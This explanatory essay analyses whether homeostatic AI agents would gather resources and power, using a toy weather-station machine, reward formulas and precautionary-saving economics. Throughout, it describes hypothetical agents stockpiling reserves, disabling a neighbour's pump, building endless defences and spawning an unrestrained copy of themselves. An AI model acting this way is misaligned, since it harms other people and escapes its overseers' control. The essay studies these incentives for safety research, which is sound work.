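# Why agents that only want to stay in balance may still gather resources and control

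## Set-points, and the dispute over whether a satisfied agent stops

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, water, blood sugar and other quantities within a suitable range. A thermostat does something similar for the temperature of a room. A homeostatic agent is one whose objective is to keep certain quantities near target values. It has a reason to act when a quantity is too low or too high, but at first sight it has no reason to act in between.

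Homeostatic agents interest AI safety researchers because they differ from the agents the field usually worries about, which try to make some quantity as large as possible and so always have a use for more money, energy or control. Researchers disagree about whether homeostatic agents avoid this problem. An agent that counts future deviations from its targets as well as present ones can gain from stockpiles, and from control over its surroundings, even while everything it regulates is exactly on target. It then matters how much the agent would gather and when it would stop.

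### A machine with a battery

A machine at a remote weather station might have the sole objective of keeping its battery near 50 units of charge. It uses 5 units an hour, and in ordinary weather a solar panel supplies 5. The 50 is a set-point, the target value of a regulated quantity. Deviation, which some authors call drive, is a number that measures how far the regulated quantities are from their set-points, and it is zero when they are all at their set-points. In this example it is the square of the gap between the charge and 50, so charges of 40 and 60 both give a deviation of 100. A disturbance is an event that pushes a regulated quantity away from its set-point, such as a storm that covers the panel for four hours, causing the charge to fall to 30.

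Besides charging and discharging, the machine can fill a tank with fuel for a small generator. That fuel would be a reserve, a stock that an agent holds outside the regulated quantity and draws on when supply fails. The machine can also repair its shelter so that storms reach the panel less often, or disable whatever drains it, such as somebody else's pump on the same line that occasionally takes some of the charge.

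Satiation is the state in which more of a good no longer improves the agent's objective. At 50 units the machine is satiated in charge, and a 51st would make things worse, but it may still be far from satiated in fuel. Suppose the storm has a one in ten chance of coming tomorrow, and count only the lowest point that the charge reaches. With an empty tank, the expected deviation is a tenth of 400, or 40. Ten units of fuel would stop the fall at 40 units of charge and cut the expected deviation to 10. Twenty units would cut it to zero, and more fuel would not help. The machine is therefore satiated in fuel at twenty units, but only because the example contains a single kind of storm of known length. Longer storms would raise that amount, and a penalty for holding fuel would lower it. A machine that scored only the present moment would have no use for the tank.

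Power is the ability to bring about many different outcomes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes this more exact by counting an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. With a full tank, the weather machine can do everything it could do with an empty one, since it can leave the fuel unused, and it can also keep going through the storm. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping power because it helps with other goals. It doesn't require valuing power for its own sake, which the weather machine doesn't do.

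### Why different goals favour the same means

Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same means are useful for very different goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His "drives" are these tendencies to act, not the deviation score above. A later text on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot. More computing power would help it play, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so its seemingly harmless goal leads it to seek both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form. He argued that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance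 of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the "therefore" in that thesis. He points out that agents have several goals and will not always serve one at the expense of the rest. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. Even an agent that does pursue power need not pursue very much of it, so an argument for catastrophe must also include a claim about the amount. The first objection is much weaker for the weather machine, which has only one goal, and that goal gives it no reason to consider the owner of the pump. The objection about amount still applies fully, because we cannot infer from the usefulness of fuel how large the tank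 will get.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and proves a version of it for agents with randomly generated goals, but still expects it to have limited predictive use. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so nobody can rank the options by power without knowing the agent's goal. With a homeostatic agent, we know the goal, or at least its form. This makes the problem easier than the general one, because we can work out what this goal favours instead of asking what most goals would favour.

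### The case that homeostatic goals are safer

The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, starts from biology. Organisms do not maximise food or warmth. Each need has an optimal zone, and going past it does harm to that very need, quite apart from side effects on others. Pihlakas regards this as a stricter principle than "mild optimisation", the proposal that AI systems should simply try less hard, because a homeostatic agent actively avoids having too much. The simple reward formula in the post is

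Reward = −Σᵢ wᵢ · (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where i runs over the agent's objectives and wᵢ is the weight of each. The best possible score is zero, and the agent reaches it when every quantity is on target.

Because the gaps are squared, effort gains less as the agent nears its target. With a weight of 1, closing a gap from 10 to 9 gains 19 points, while closing it from 1 to 0 gains 1 point. Squaring also means that an agent with several objectives does best by attending to whichever is furthest from its target. If the weather machine also had to regulate its temperature, it would lose 50 points for a gap of 5 in each quantity, but 100 for a gap of 10 in one and none in the other. Nor can the agent make up for neglecting one objective by overshooting another. As Pihlakas puts it, eating twice the normal amount does not compensate for a lack of drink.

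From this Pihlakas concludes that a homeostatic agent is "content to remain idle" once all its targets are met. An agent told to make 100 paperclips makes about 100 and does not look for tiny improvements. A homeostatic agent should also be easier to correct. Its designers can build it on the assumption that the set-points may change, which often makes planning far ahead counterproductive, and an agent in equilibrium has no strong incentive to stop people from giving it new targets.

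It is less clear how much of this holds for an agent that plans ahead. The formula scores a single moment, and for that moment the conclusion about rest is plainly right. But the formula does not settle how an agent adds up moments, and the argument about correction depends on the agent not planning indefinitely. (Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a model from neuroscience, rewards each reduction in deviation instead of scoring the gap itself.) Pihlakas also notes that an objective can be bounded at any one time but unbounded across time. A person's need for novelty may be satisfied today and return tomorrow. Similarly, the weather machine never needs more than 50 units in its battery, but at 5 units an hour it uses 43,800 in a year, and its total use has no limit if it runs forever.

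The post ends by conceding that some instrumental objectives "could still have unbounded nature", such as accumulating money and building guarantees against future risks. The fuel tank is one such guarantee. Pihlakas offers three replies. Economists usually describe such goods with diminishing returns, so an agent with several goals would at some point do better to turn to another of them. The agent's homeostatic goals would also restrain the accumulation, and reducing risk too much in the short term may leave a system more fragile in the long run. The first reply is the most useful, but it shows only that each further unit of fuel is worth less than the last. Whether the machine stops depends on what else it could do with its effort, and a machine with one goal and spare time may have nothing else to do.

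### The case that satiation is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite side in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They grant that some preferences can be fully satisfied. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen do not keep stockpiling canisters. They argue, however, that an agent's preferences taken together are much harder to satisfy than most of its preferences taken singly. They give three conditions and think any one of them is enough to make an AI prefer that all available resources go to its ends.

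1. The agent has one goal that never satiates. A satiable preference for oxygen plus an insatiable preference for improving the world makes an insatiable set. If the weather machine also had the goal of recording as many measurements as possible, its steady battery would put no limit on the instruments and energy it could use.
2. The agent has one goal that it is never certain it has achieved. Further resources can then push its confidence up by ever smaller amounts. The weather machine reads its charge from a gauge, and it could always add another gauge to check the first.
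3. The agent has one thing that it wishes to defend until the end of time. It can then always use more matter for defences, even against visitors who might arrive in millions of years. For the weather machine, the thing to defend would be its future supply of charge.

The first condition does not apply to an agent whose goals are all homeostatic, but real systems may not be like that. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the more messy and complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard or impossible to satisfy fully. The second and third conditions apply even to a purely homeostatic agent, and are harder for Pihlakas to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate both with an AI that cares only about painting a particular car red. It could keep making extra sure that the car was red, and keep building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

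Bostrom had made both arguments earlier, with a condition attached. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep checking whether it had really made them, and acquire more resources for the checks, "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". An agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build ever stronger defences around it. This could continue even with steeply declining returns, because mature technology would keep making those resources easier to obtain. So both arguments depend on whether the shrinking benefit of more resources still exceeds what the agent gives up to get them, which may also shrink. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky and Soares calculate this for a particular objective.

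An agent can also have a stopping point but reach it far too late for everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI that can be satisfied may not be easy to satisfy. It might want only one solar system, which could be ours. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival to it. In the weather station example, the best tank size may be finite but still large enough to hold all the fuel in the district, and the pump may be worth disabling however small the tank is.

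Another dispute is whether a satisfied agent stays harmless if it can delegate. A reader's comment under Pihlakas's post imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort mildly unpleasant. It would not bother to build a fortress around the bin, but it might rent a server and start a copy of itself, without the laziness, that would. Pihlakas found this plausible but denied that making the copy would be effortless, and answered that a properly constructed copy would have the same multiple goals as the original, so building walls would be only one use of its effort. On this view, homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

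Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce such restraint in a very capable system. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* calls the argument about adding satisfied and unsatisfied preferences a simplification. They think the underlying reason is that "push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and then stopping. This is a prediction about what training produces, so analysing a reward formula cannot confirm or refute it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a limited use for satiation in the meantime. Its *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs the unintended things they want when these are easy to provide, much as societies try to keep their members from having to steal food, but considers this "not an indefinitely scalable solution".

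### What a judge of such an agent has to find out

The two sides mostly describe different agents. Pihlakas describes an agent with many goals, a short planning horizon and better uses for its time, while the owner of the red car has one goal, an endless future and freely available materials. Where a given agent falls between them depends on the answers to six questions.

- What does the agent minimise? It could be the deviation at this moment, the sum of all future deviations, or the chance of ever missing the target, and the fuel tank is worth something different under each.
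- How does the penalty grow with the size of a miss? A square makes one large miss worse than several small ones with the same total, and other penalties do not.
- How much weight does the future get? A low weight makes a reserve for next year less attractive. It need not end accumulation, because, as Bostrom notes, discounting shrinks the present cost of a later acquisition along with its benefit.
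- What disturbances occur, how often, and is there a largest one? The 20 units of fuel were enough only because no storm lasted longer than four hours.
- What does the agent know of its own state? If its gauge may be wrong, a reading of 50 leaves some expected deviation, and better gauges become worth having.
- What does it cost to acquire and hold things? Bostrom accepts that agents without cheap means of acquiring resources, or with equally powerful rivals, may often find further accumulation not worth the expense. For the weather machine the costs might be a leaking tank, the charge it spends on fetching fuel, or an owner who comes to see what has happened to the pump.

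## What the agent minimises, and what is left to gain once it is satisfied

Researchers use the word "homeostatic" for at least four kinds of agent, each with a different objective. Under any of the four objectives, the weather machine would keep its battery near 50 units in calm weather, but its reasons for filling the fuel tank would be very different.

### Four objectives with one name

The simplest objective is to reduce the current deviation. A thermostat behaves as if it had this objective. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes older models of bodily regulation in much the same way, with a deviation triggering a direct corrective response such as eating. In some of these models, an anticipated deviation can also trigger the response. A purely reactive weather machine would charge its battery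 at 40 units, stop at 50 and never collect fuel in advance.

An agent can instead minimise the sum of its future deviations. The sum usually gives less weight to later ones, through a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each step relative to the step before. If D(t) is the deviation at step t, the agent minimises the expected value of

D(1) + γ·D(2) + γ²·D(3) + …

At γ = 0.99, a deviation 100 steps later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, while at γ = 0.5 a deviation ten steps later counts less than 0.1% as much.

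Another objective is to stay within a band for as long as possible, or with the highest possible probability, with no penalty for movement inside it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), a study of helping among simulated agents, measures success this way. In one of its environments, an agent's energy falls by 0.003 a step and a meal adds 0.1. The episode ends if either of the two agents' energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, and a longer episode counts as better performance. An agent that cared only about episode length would have no reason to prefer the set-point of 0. It could last about 333 steps without a meal from 0 and about 633 from 0.9, so it would do well to store energy in its own body by staying near the top of the band. However, Yoshida and Man trained their agents by rewarding reductions in the squared distance from 0, and on that measure 0.9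 is much worse than 0.

That reward comes from Keramati and Gutkin, who set out to connect the regulation of the body with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They define the reward for a step as the reduction in deviation:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

The weather machine's deviation is the squared gap between its charge and its target of 50 units. Charging from 30 to 40 units lowers the deviation from 400 to 100, which earns 300 points. Going from 40 to 50 earns another 100, staying at 50 earns nothing, and going on to 60 loses 100.

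These objectives are hard to tell apart by watching an agent in a calm setting. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could raise or lower their internal state by one unit per trial. Agents that started at the set-point stayed within a limited range of it, even with a discount factor of 0 or 1. But nothing outside the agents disturbed them, so they had nothing to prepare for.

Another simulation, in which the supply changes, is more revealing. Each lever press gives an animal 1 gram of some good during the first hour and 0.125 grams during the second. An animal that only tries to stay above a threshold presses whenever it falls below, so it moves straight from a slow steady rate to a fast steady one. An animal that tries to stay as close as possible to the set-point waits for the usual interval, then finds the dose too small. It presses several times in quick succession to get back to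 the set-point, then settles at a slower rate. Keramati and Gutkin offer this burst as a testable prediction of their theory.

### What a reward for improvement adds up to

It may seem that an agent with the drive-reduction reward cares only about getting better, and that it would welcome a storm because it could then earn points by recovering. Adding up the rewards shows that this is wrong as long as γ is below 1. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted return is

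[D(0) − D(1)] + γ·[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²·[D(2) − D(3)] + … + γ^(T−1)·[D(T−1) − D(T)]

Each deviation between the first and the last appears twice. D(1), for example, appears once with a weight of −1, as the place where the first step ended, and once with a weight of +γ, as the place where the second began. Together these give −(1−γ)·D(1). The same happens to D(2), with everything multiplied by γ, and so on. The sum therefore collapses, or "telescopes", to

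G = D(0) − (1−γ)·[D(1) + γ·D(2) + … + γ^(T−2)·D(T−1)] − γ^(T−1)·D(T)

The agent cannot change D(0), its starting deviation. The rest of the expression consists of future deviations, all with a minus sign, so maximising the reward means minimising those deviations. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set-point, where D(T) is zero and the last term disappears. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result and conclude that such agents are in effect solving a forward control problem.

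Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, keeps the last term, which matters when an episode can end away from the set-point. At γ = 0.99, the final deviation counts about a hundred times as much as the one just before it, because γ^(T−1)·D(T) is exactly what the agent would lose if the final deviation lasted forever. A designer who splits training into short episodes therefore gives the agent a strong incentive to end each one near the set-point.

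Two routes for the weather machine show the effect of γ. Both start at a charge of 30 and end at 50 three steps later. On the direct route, the charge rises to 40, then to 50, and stays there. On the careless route, it stays at 30, drops to 20, and then jumps to 50. The deviations after the start are 100, 0 and 0 on the direct route, and 400, 900 and 0 on the careless one. At γ = 0.9, the direct route returns 390 points and the careless one 279. At γ = 1, both return 400.

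With no discounting, the formula simplifies to D(0) − D(T), so only the final deviation matters. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, where climbs and descents cancel out and only the heights of the start and finish matter. They point out that such an agent would be indifferent between a short path to the set-point and one that nearly killed it on the way, and conclude that discounting is necessary for stability. That conclusion holds for rewards based on reductions in deviation. An agent that directly minimises the sum of its deviations can tell the two routes apart without discounting, because the sum is 100 on the direct route and 1,300 on the careless one.

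The formula also limits the return. Since no deviation is negative, the agent can never collect more than D(0). Metoyer uses this to cap the return from three simulated needs at 0.75, although in the experiments a trained agent could still end up neglecting its task for a shortcut that reset its needs. For an agent that starts at its set-point, D(0) is zero, so the best possible return is zero and the agent can only avoid losses from then on. However, capping the return puts no fixed limit on what an agent might do to avoid a loss.

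This holds only if the reward consists entirely of differences in deviation. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus T for each portion of especially tasty food. With this bonus, a simulated animal that starts 50 units below its set-point settles above it. With a squared penalty and portions of size K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set-point by T/(2K). A bonus of 40 points each time the weather machine took on 5 units of charge would raise its target from 50 to 54. The machine would also collect the bonus again after every hour's consumption, so the old ceiling on its total return would no longer apply.

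### Why an agent acts when nothing is wrong

Keramati and Gutkin give an example of animals acting before they have any deficit. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. Experimenters injected rats with it daily, always after the same cue. The rats' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to start warming up in advance. Agents trained on the drive-reduction reward learn to do the same, because responding early gives them a higher discounted total reward over the following day.

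According to Yoshida and colleagues, such a response is worthwhile only if the error it causes beforehand is smaller than the error it prevents. They also describe fever as a detour of this kind. An infection disturbs the body's immune signals, and a rise in temperature helps to bring them back to normal, so a larger temperature error for a while makes the total error smaller. A homeostatic agent that looks ahead may therefore act even when it is at a set-point, and may leave the set-point on purpose.

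The general argument needs only four steps.

1. At the set-point the present deviation is zero, so no action can reduce it.
2. Disturbances will sometimes push the agent away from the set-point, so its expected future deviation is above zero.
3. The agent's objective counts future deviations, so it has an expected loss even while it is exactly on target.
4. Any action that cuts this loss by more than the action costs improves the objective.

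Suppose that a shock arrives with probability λ in each step, and that each shock costs the agent L before things return to normal. The expected loss per step is λL, and the discounted sum over an endless future is

λL + γλL + γ²λL + … = λL/(1−γ)

With λ = 0.05 and L = 1, a shock comes once in twenty steps on average. The expected loss is 5 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.5. The present loss is zero in both cases, so the agents look equally satisfied from their current states, but the agent with γ = 0.99 would gain fifty times as much from getting rid of the shocks.

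A reserve lowers L because the agent recovers faster or falls less far. A better shelter lowers λ. Disabling the neighbour's pump also lowers λ, and it counts the same in the formula as any other way of doing so. The argument therefore establishes a motive, but not which means the agent will choose or, so far, how much it will seek.

### How much protection is worth buying

A small model gives a first answer on the amount. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of any existing system. The agent can buy x units of protection, once, at a price of c per unit. Protection reduces the chance of a shock from λ to λe^(−ax), where a measures how effective each unit is. With a = 1, each unit removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. The agent minimises the expected loss plus the cost:

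λL·e^(−ax)/(1−γ) + c·x

It should keep buying as long as the next unit saves more than it costs. Setting the saving equal to the price gives

x* = (1/a)·ln[aλL/(c(1−γ))]

or zero if the logarithm is negative. With λ = 0.05, L = 1 and a = 1 as before, the results are as follows.

| γ | Price per unit (c) | Expected loss without protection | Units bought (x*) | Chance of a shock per step afterwards |
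|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 5 | 3.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 50 | 6.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 5 | 8.5 | 1 in 100,000 |

The impatient agent gives some weight to the future but buys no protection, because a whole unit would cost it 0.1 and save it only about 0.06. The others buy protection until any more would cost more than it saves, which leaves them with some risk. An agent that buys any protection always stops at the same remaining risk, c(1−γ)/(aL), however dangerous its surroundings were to begin with, so it buys more in a more dangerous place.

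The amount the agent wants grows only logarithmically, because the first few units remove most of the danger and leave little for later ones to remove. Raising the stakes tenfold, or cutting the price to a tenth, adds only 2.3 units. For the agent with γ = 0.99 to want 20 units, the price would have to fall to about one hundred-millionth.

When the agent gives up nothing for protection, it has no such stopping point. The remaining risk never reaches zero, so one more unit always helps a little. At 20 units the expected loss has fallen from 5 to about 0.00000001, but a strict minimiser still prefers 21. Bostrom's agent that endlessly checks its paperclips is an example, and he also set the condition that checking has no relevant downside. In the model, the agent eventually stops if it must give up any fixed amount per unit, however small.

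How soon the agent stops buying protection depends on the assumption that each unit removes a fixed share of the risk. Suppose instead that x units reduce the chance of a shock to λ/(1+x), so that halving an already small risk takes roughly twice as many units. The optimum is then √[λL/(c(1−γ))] − 1, which grows as a square root rather than a logarithm. The agent with γ = 0.99 buys 6.1 units at a price of 0.1, not far from the earlier answer, but 70 units at a price of 0.001. At a price of one hundred-millionth it buys over 22,000, compared with 20 in the first version of the model. The slow growth in that version therefore comes from how well protection works, not from homeostasis, and is not enough to show that a real agent's demands will be modest.

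Patience raises the demand for protection only to the extent that the benefits come later than the costs, so it also matters whether the agent pays once or keeps paying. If each unit costs c in every step, like rent on a fuel store, the total cost is cx/(1−γ). The discounting then cancels out, and the best amount is (1/a)·ln(aλL/c) at every discount factor. With c = 0.001, both the patient agent and the impatient one hold 3.9 units.

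### The same shocks under the other objectives

So far the agent has minimised the discounted sum of its deviations. The other objectives lead to quite different purchases in the same surroundings.

An agent that only corrects present deviations has no reason to spend resources on protection against future ones. While it is on target, even protection that required no resources would have no value to it.

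Maximising the drive-reduction reward is the same as minimising future deviations only if nothing else enters the score. The telescoped sum multiplies those deviations by 1−γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. When a shock hits, the agent loses L, but it regains nearly all of that one step later by recovering. Its net loss is (1−γ)·L, a hundredth of what the summed-deviation agent loses. If the price of protection enters the reward at full weight, the agent therefore buys no protection at a price of 0.1, and at 0.001 it buys 3.9 units instead of 8.5.

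This reduction in the penalty for shocks is easily lost. If the agent protects itself by using up the regulated quantity, such as charge, that use is also a brief deviation and its penalty shrinks by the same factor, so the original amounts return. Multiplying the reward by a constant can have the same effect. Yoshida and Man multiply theirs by 100, which at γ = 0.99 would exactly offset the factor of 0.01. Penalties for long deviations shrink by the same factor as those for short ones, but they start out larger. At γ = 0.99, a deviation of L that lasts 100 steps lowers the summed-deviation agent's return by about 63L and the drive-reduction agent's by about 0.63L, which may still make the deviation worth avoiding. A designer who adds a drive-reduction reward to other rewards has to check these weights before concluding anything about how much the agent will gather.

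Under the band objective, by contrast, each further unit of protection adds more expected time in the band than the last. Suppose that a single shock takes the agent out of the band for good, and that it earns one point for every step before that. Without protection it expects to last 20 steps. One unit raises this to 54, two to 148 and five to about 2,970, because each unit multiplies the expected time by the same factor. Without discounting, the agent never reaches a point where it should stop adding protection, whatever fixed number of points it gives up for each unit. Discounting restores a limit, because the discounted total can't exceed 100 points at γ = 0.99, but an exit still makes the agent lose all its future points instead of causing one bad step.

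| Objective | Units bought at a price of 0.1 | At 0.001 | When free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the present deviation | 0 | 0 | no gain from any |
| Reward for each reduction, γ = 0.99 | 0 | 3.9 | no limit |
| Discounted sum of deviations, γ = 0.99 | 3.9 | 8.5 | no limit |
| Discounted time in the band, γ = 0.99 | 8.5 | 13.1 | no limit |
| Expected time in the band, no discounting | no limit | no limit | no limit |

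An agent that maximises the probability of staying in the band for a fixed number of steps is less extreme than the one in the last row, since a probability can't rise above 1. The two are easy to confuse in conversation because "stay alive as long as you can" and "be reasonably sure of surviving the year" both sound like homeostasis, though only the second can be fully met.

### A maximiser in disguise?

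In a debate about this difference on an AI safety forum, one participant preferred homeostatic agents as partners because their conflicts with others would be predictable. Such an agent has several drives that switch on when something runs low and off once it has enough. When thirsty, it might betray someone who stands between it and water, but others can see that coming. An agent that maximises some quantity over the whole future might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner for a tiny gain.

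A critic replied that if these agents try to make future imbalance less likely, they are really unbounded maximisers that only look homeostatic. The critic thought that agents that don't try to do this are probably not powerful, because powerful agency consists in steering distant parts of the world towards a target. The critic allowed that someone could deliberately design a very capable system with short-sighted goals, but did not expect crude selection or training to produce one.

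The defender answered that a homeostatic agent would act when it predicted that some quantity would leave its acceptable range, and only until the prediction was acceptable again. Such an agent would reduce future imbalance only when it was above a threshold, which is different from minimising it. Reducing imbalance would also be one drive among several, and the defender asked what pressure would raise it above all the others and set its acceptable level to an extreme.

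The first half of the dilemma is right that the agent in the protection model is fully an optimiser, but wrong about how much protection it acquires. An agent that minimises its discounted deviations works on the future even while its present needs are met. This weakens the claim about predictability, since the weather machine might disable the pump on a fine day with a full battery. But at a price of 0.1, the agent stops at 3.9 units of protection. It is "unbounded" only if the price is zero or close to it, or if its objective is something like expected time in the band.

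The second half is partly right. An agent that ignores the future is unprepared for every shock, and it would not last in a harsh environment. But it is not necessarily harmless. At a charge of 30, the purely reactive machine may still do drastic things to get back to 50, and doing them well may take considerable skill, but it has no reason to continue once it gets there. To recover over many steps, it must also value a later state, so a capable agent with no concern at all for the future is hard to build.

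The defender's threshold is a strong advantage for an agent surrounded by cheap resources, because it caps how much protection the agent buys. Suppose the agent accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a shock per step. It then buys ln(0.05/0.001) = 3.9 units, the same as the minimiser with γ = 0.99 and a price of 0.1. If protection becomes free, the minimiser keeps buying without limit, while the threshold agent still stops at 3.9 units.

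The threshold agent has its own weaknesses. It doesn't compare benefits with costs, so it will buy its 3.9 units at a price of 10, when the minimiser would buy none. If no amount of protection can bring the risk below one in 500, it never reaches its threshold and never stops trying. The threshold must also cover a limited period. The agent needs 15.4 units to keep the chance of any shock below 1% over the next million steps, but no fixed amount can keep it below 1% forever, because even a tiny constant risk eventually produces a shock. A threshold with no time limit leads back to the case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, of an agent defending something until the end of time.

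The two participants disagreed about whether training would produce an agent that stops at a threshold or one that keeps minimising. The critic pointed to people, who often pursue money, power and security far beyond their immediate needs. The defender saw most people and institutions as bundles of drives that do switch off. The model can't settle this, but it shows how pressure towards a minimiser would arise. If the training score penalises both deviations and the resources used to prevent them, an agent that stops at a fixed threshold scores worse than one that keeps going whenever protection takes few resources, so training will tend to favour the second. To preserve the threshold, the designer has to build it into the score, so that the agent gains nothing by reducing risk below that level.

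## How the penalty for missing the target shapes the wish for reserves

In the protection model, every shock did the agent the same fixed amount of harm. Usually the harm depends on how far the shock pushes the agent from its set-point and how the penalty grows with that distance. For some penalties, future risk gives the agent no reason to hold a reserve.

Most of the theory comes from economists who study how people save when their income is uncertain. It applies fairly directly to homeostatic agents, with consumption as the regulated quantity and savings as the reserve. If the penalty is squared, the set-point corresponds to the consumer's bliss point, the level of consumption at which more adds nothing.

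### Why risk alone is not a reason to save

Suppose an agent plans to be x units above its set-point in the next period, and a disturbance ε then moves it up or down. Its expected squared deviation is

E[(x + ε)²] = (x + E[ε])² + Var(ε)

where E[ε] is the average disturbance and Var(ε), the variance, measures how widely the disturbance is spread around that average. The agent can only choose x, and x does not appear in the variance. The best choice is therefore x = −E[ε], however wild the disturbances are. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the agent acts as if the disturbance were certain to take its average value.

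The result holds only if the penalty is squared, the dynamics are linear, and there are no limits such as a battery that cannot go below empty or a ban on borrowing. Linear dynamics means that each unit the agent sets aside adds the same amount to its later level whatever happens.

An agent whose penalty is the square of its shortfall still dislikes risk. If it expects to be 4 units short, its penalty is 16. If it has equal odds of being 6 or 2 units short, its expected penalty rises to 20. But saving does not reduce the extra 4 points. The value of one more unit is twice the shortfall, so it is 12 in the bad case and 4 in the good one. The average is 8, the same as without the risk.

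Storms are different because they only take charge away, which lowers the average. *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025) proves that in a simple two-period economy, a risk of pure loss makes any risk-averse consumer save. The weather machine's one in ten chance of losing 20 units is an average loss of 2. If the machine had to keep its whole cushion in the battery instead of the fuel tank, its best charge before the storm would be 52, which would cut the expected deviation only from 40 to 36.

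### Prudence

According to a survey by Baiardi, Magnani and Menegatti (2019), *The theory of precautionary saving*, Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) was the first to show that disliking risk is not enough to make a consumer save more when future income becomes uncertain. The value of an extra unit of consumption must also rise faster and faster as the consumer gets poorer.

If the penalty is the fourth power of the deviation, uncertainty about the shortfall makes reserves more valuable to an agent below its set-point. The marginal value of a stored unit is four times the cube of the shortfall, so it is 256 at a shortfall of 4. If the shortfall is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the marginal value is either 32 or 864, which averages 448, even though the average shortfall is still 4.

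Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, gave this property the name prudence and a measure:

prudence = −V′′′/V′′

V is the value of the agent's future as a function of the stock it carries forward, and the primes mark second and third derivatives. For a homeostatic agent, V is minus the expected future penalty. An objective is prudent if risk alone raises the amount saved. Kimball describes prudence as "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself" and distinguishes it from risk aversion, which is how much one dislikes uncertainty.

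When an agent faces a small risk, the extra wealth it would need to consume as much as before is roughly its prudence times half the variance. With the fourth-power penalty and a shortfall of 4, prudence is 0.5. A swing of 2 units either way has a variance of 4, so the agent would need about 1 extra unit (the exact figure is 0.97). With a squared penalty, V′′′ is zero, so the agent would need no extra wealth.

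An agent whose penalty grows with the fourth power of its distance from the set-point has no wish for reserves when it is exactly at the set-point and shocks are symmetric. Its prudence turns negative above the set-point, so the danger of having far too much cancels the danger of having far too little. A steep penalty alone therefore doesn't lead an agent to build reserves if its only store is the regulated quantity itself.

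### How a limit brings the motive back

Simulations in the 1980s showed consumers with quadratic utility saving against risk once they could not borrow freely. *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* (Carroll and Kimball, 2001) explains why. An agent that can borrow spreads a loss over many periods, so each period bears only a little of it. An agent at its borrowing limit has to take the whole loss at once. The value of an extra unit therefore falls steeply with wealth while the limit binds, and more gently above that point. Any risk that could leave the agent on either side of that point raises the average value of what it saves, much as the fourth-power penalty does.

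Suppose an agent needs 10 units tomorrow and 10 the day after, with a squared penalty for shortfalls on both days. It will receive 8 units on the second day, so if it has 8 tomorrow, it is 2 short each day. Now let tomorrow's amount be 6 or 10 with equal odds. An agent that can borrow from the second day is 3 or 1 short tomorrow, which still averages 2. An agent that can save but not borrow is 4 or 1 short, which averages 2.5. With a squared penalty, the value of an extra unit is proportional to the average shortfall, so the risk makes a unit saved for tomorrow a quarter more valuable to the agent that can't borrow.

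If tomorrow's amount were either 4 or 6, the agent would be below the limit in both cases, and the average shortfall would be the same as with 5 for certain. The risk would then create no motive to save. The same is true if the agent will be comfortably above the limit whatever happens. The motive also doesn't grow if the original amounts of 6 and 10 each become uncertain by one unit, because the first stays below the kink at 8 and the second stays above it.

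Carroll and Kimball prove that the motive spreads back to all earlier periods, at any level of wealth from which the limit may or may not bind later. An agent can therefore start saving long before any shortage. They suggest that this may explain why so many households name precaution as their main reason for saving, though relatively few report having been refused credit or otherwise constrained. Their proof works backwards from a last period, but the effect doesn't require one. Nishiyama and Kato (2011), in *On the Concavity of the Consumption Function with a Quadratic Utility*, find the same bend in the spending rule of a consumer who lives forever and faces no risk, so the limit alone must produce it.

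Carroll and Kimball found, to their own surprise, that adding a limit or risk can weaken the motive to hold reserves. Suppose that an agent may not borrow on Wednesday. If it is poor on Tuesday, it borrows then and runs into the limit a day later. If it may not borrow on Tuesday either, it must reach Wednesday with more in hand, and Wednesday's limit may no longer matter. In that case, the kink that the limit caused in Tuesday's plans disappears, and so does the extra saving against small risks around that level of wealth.

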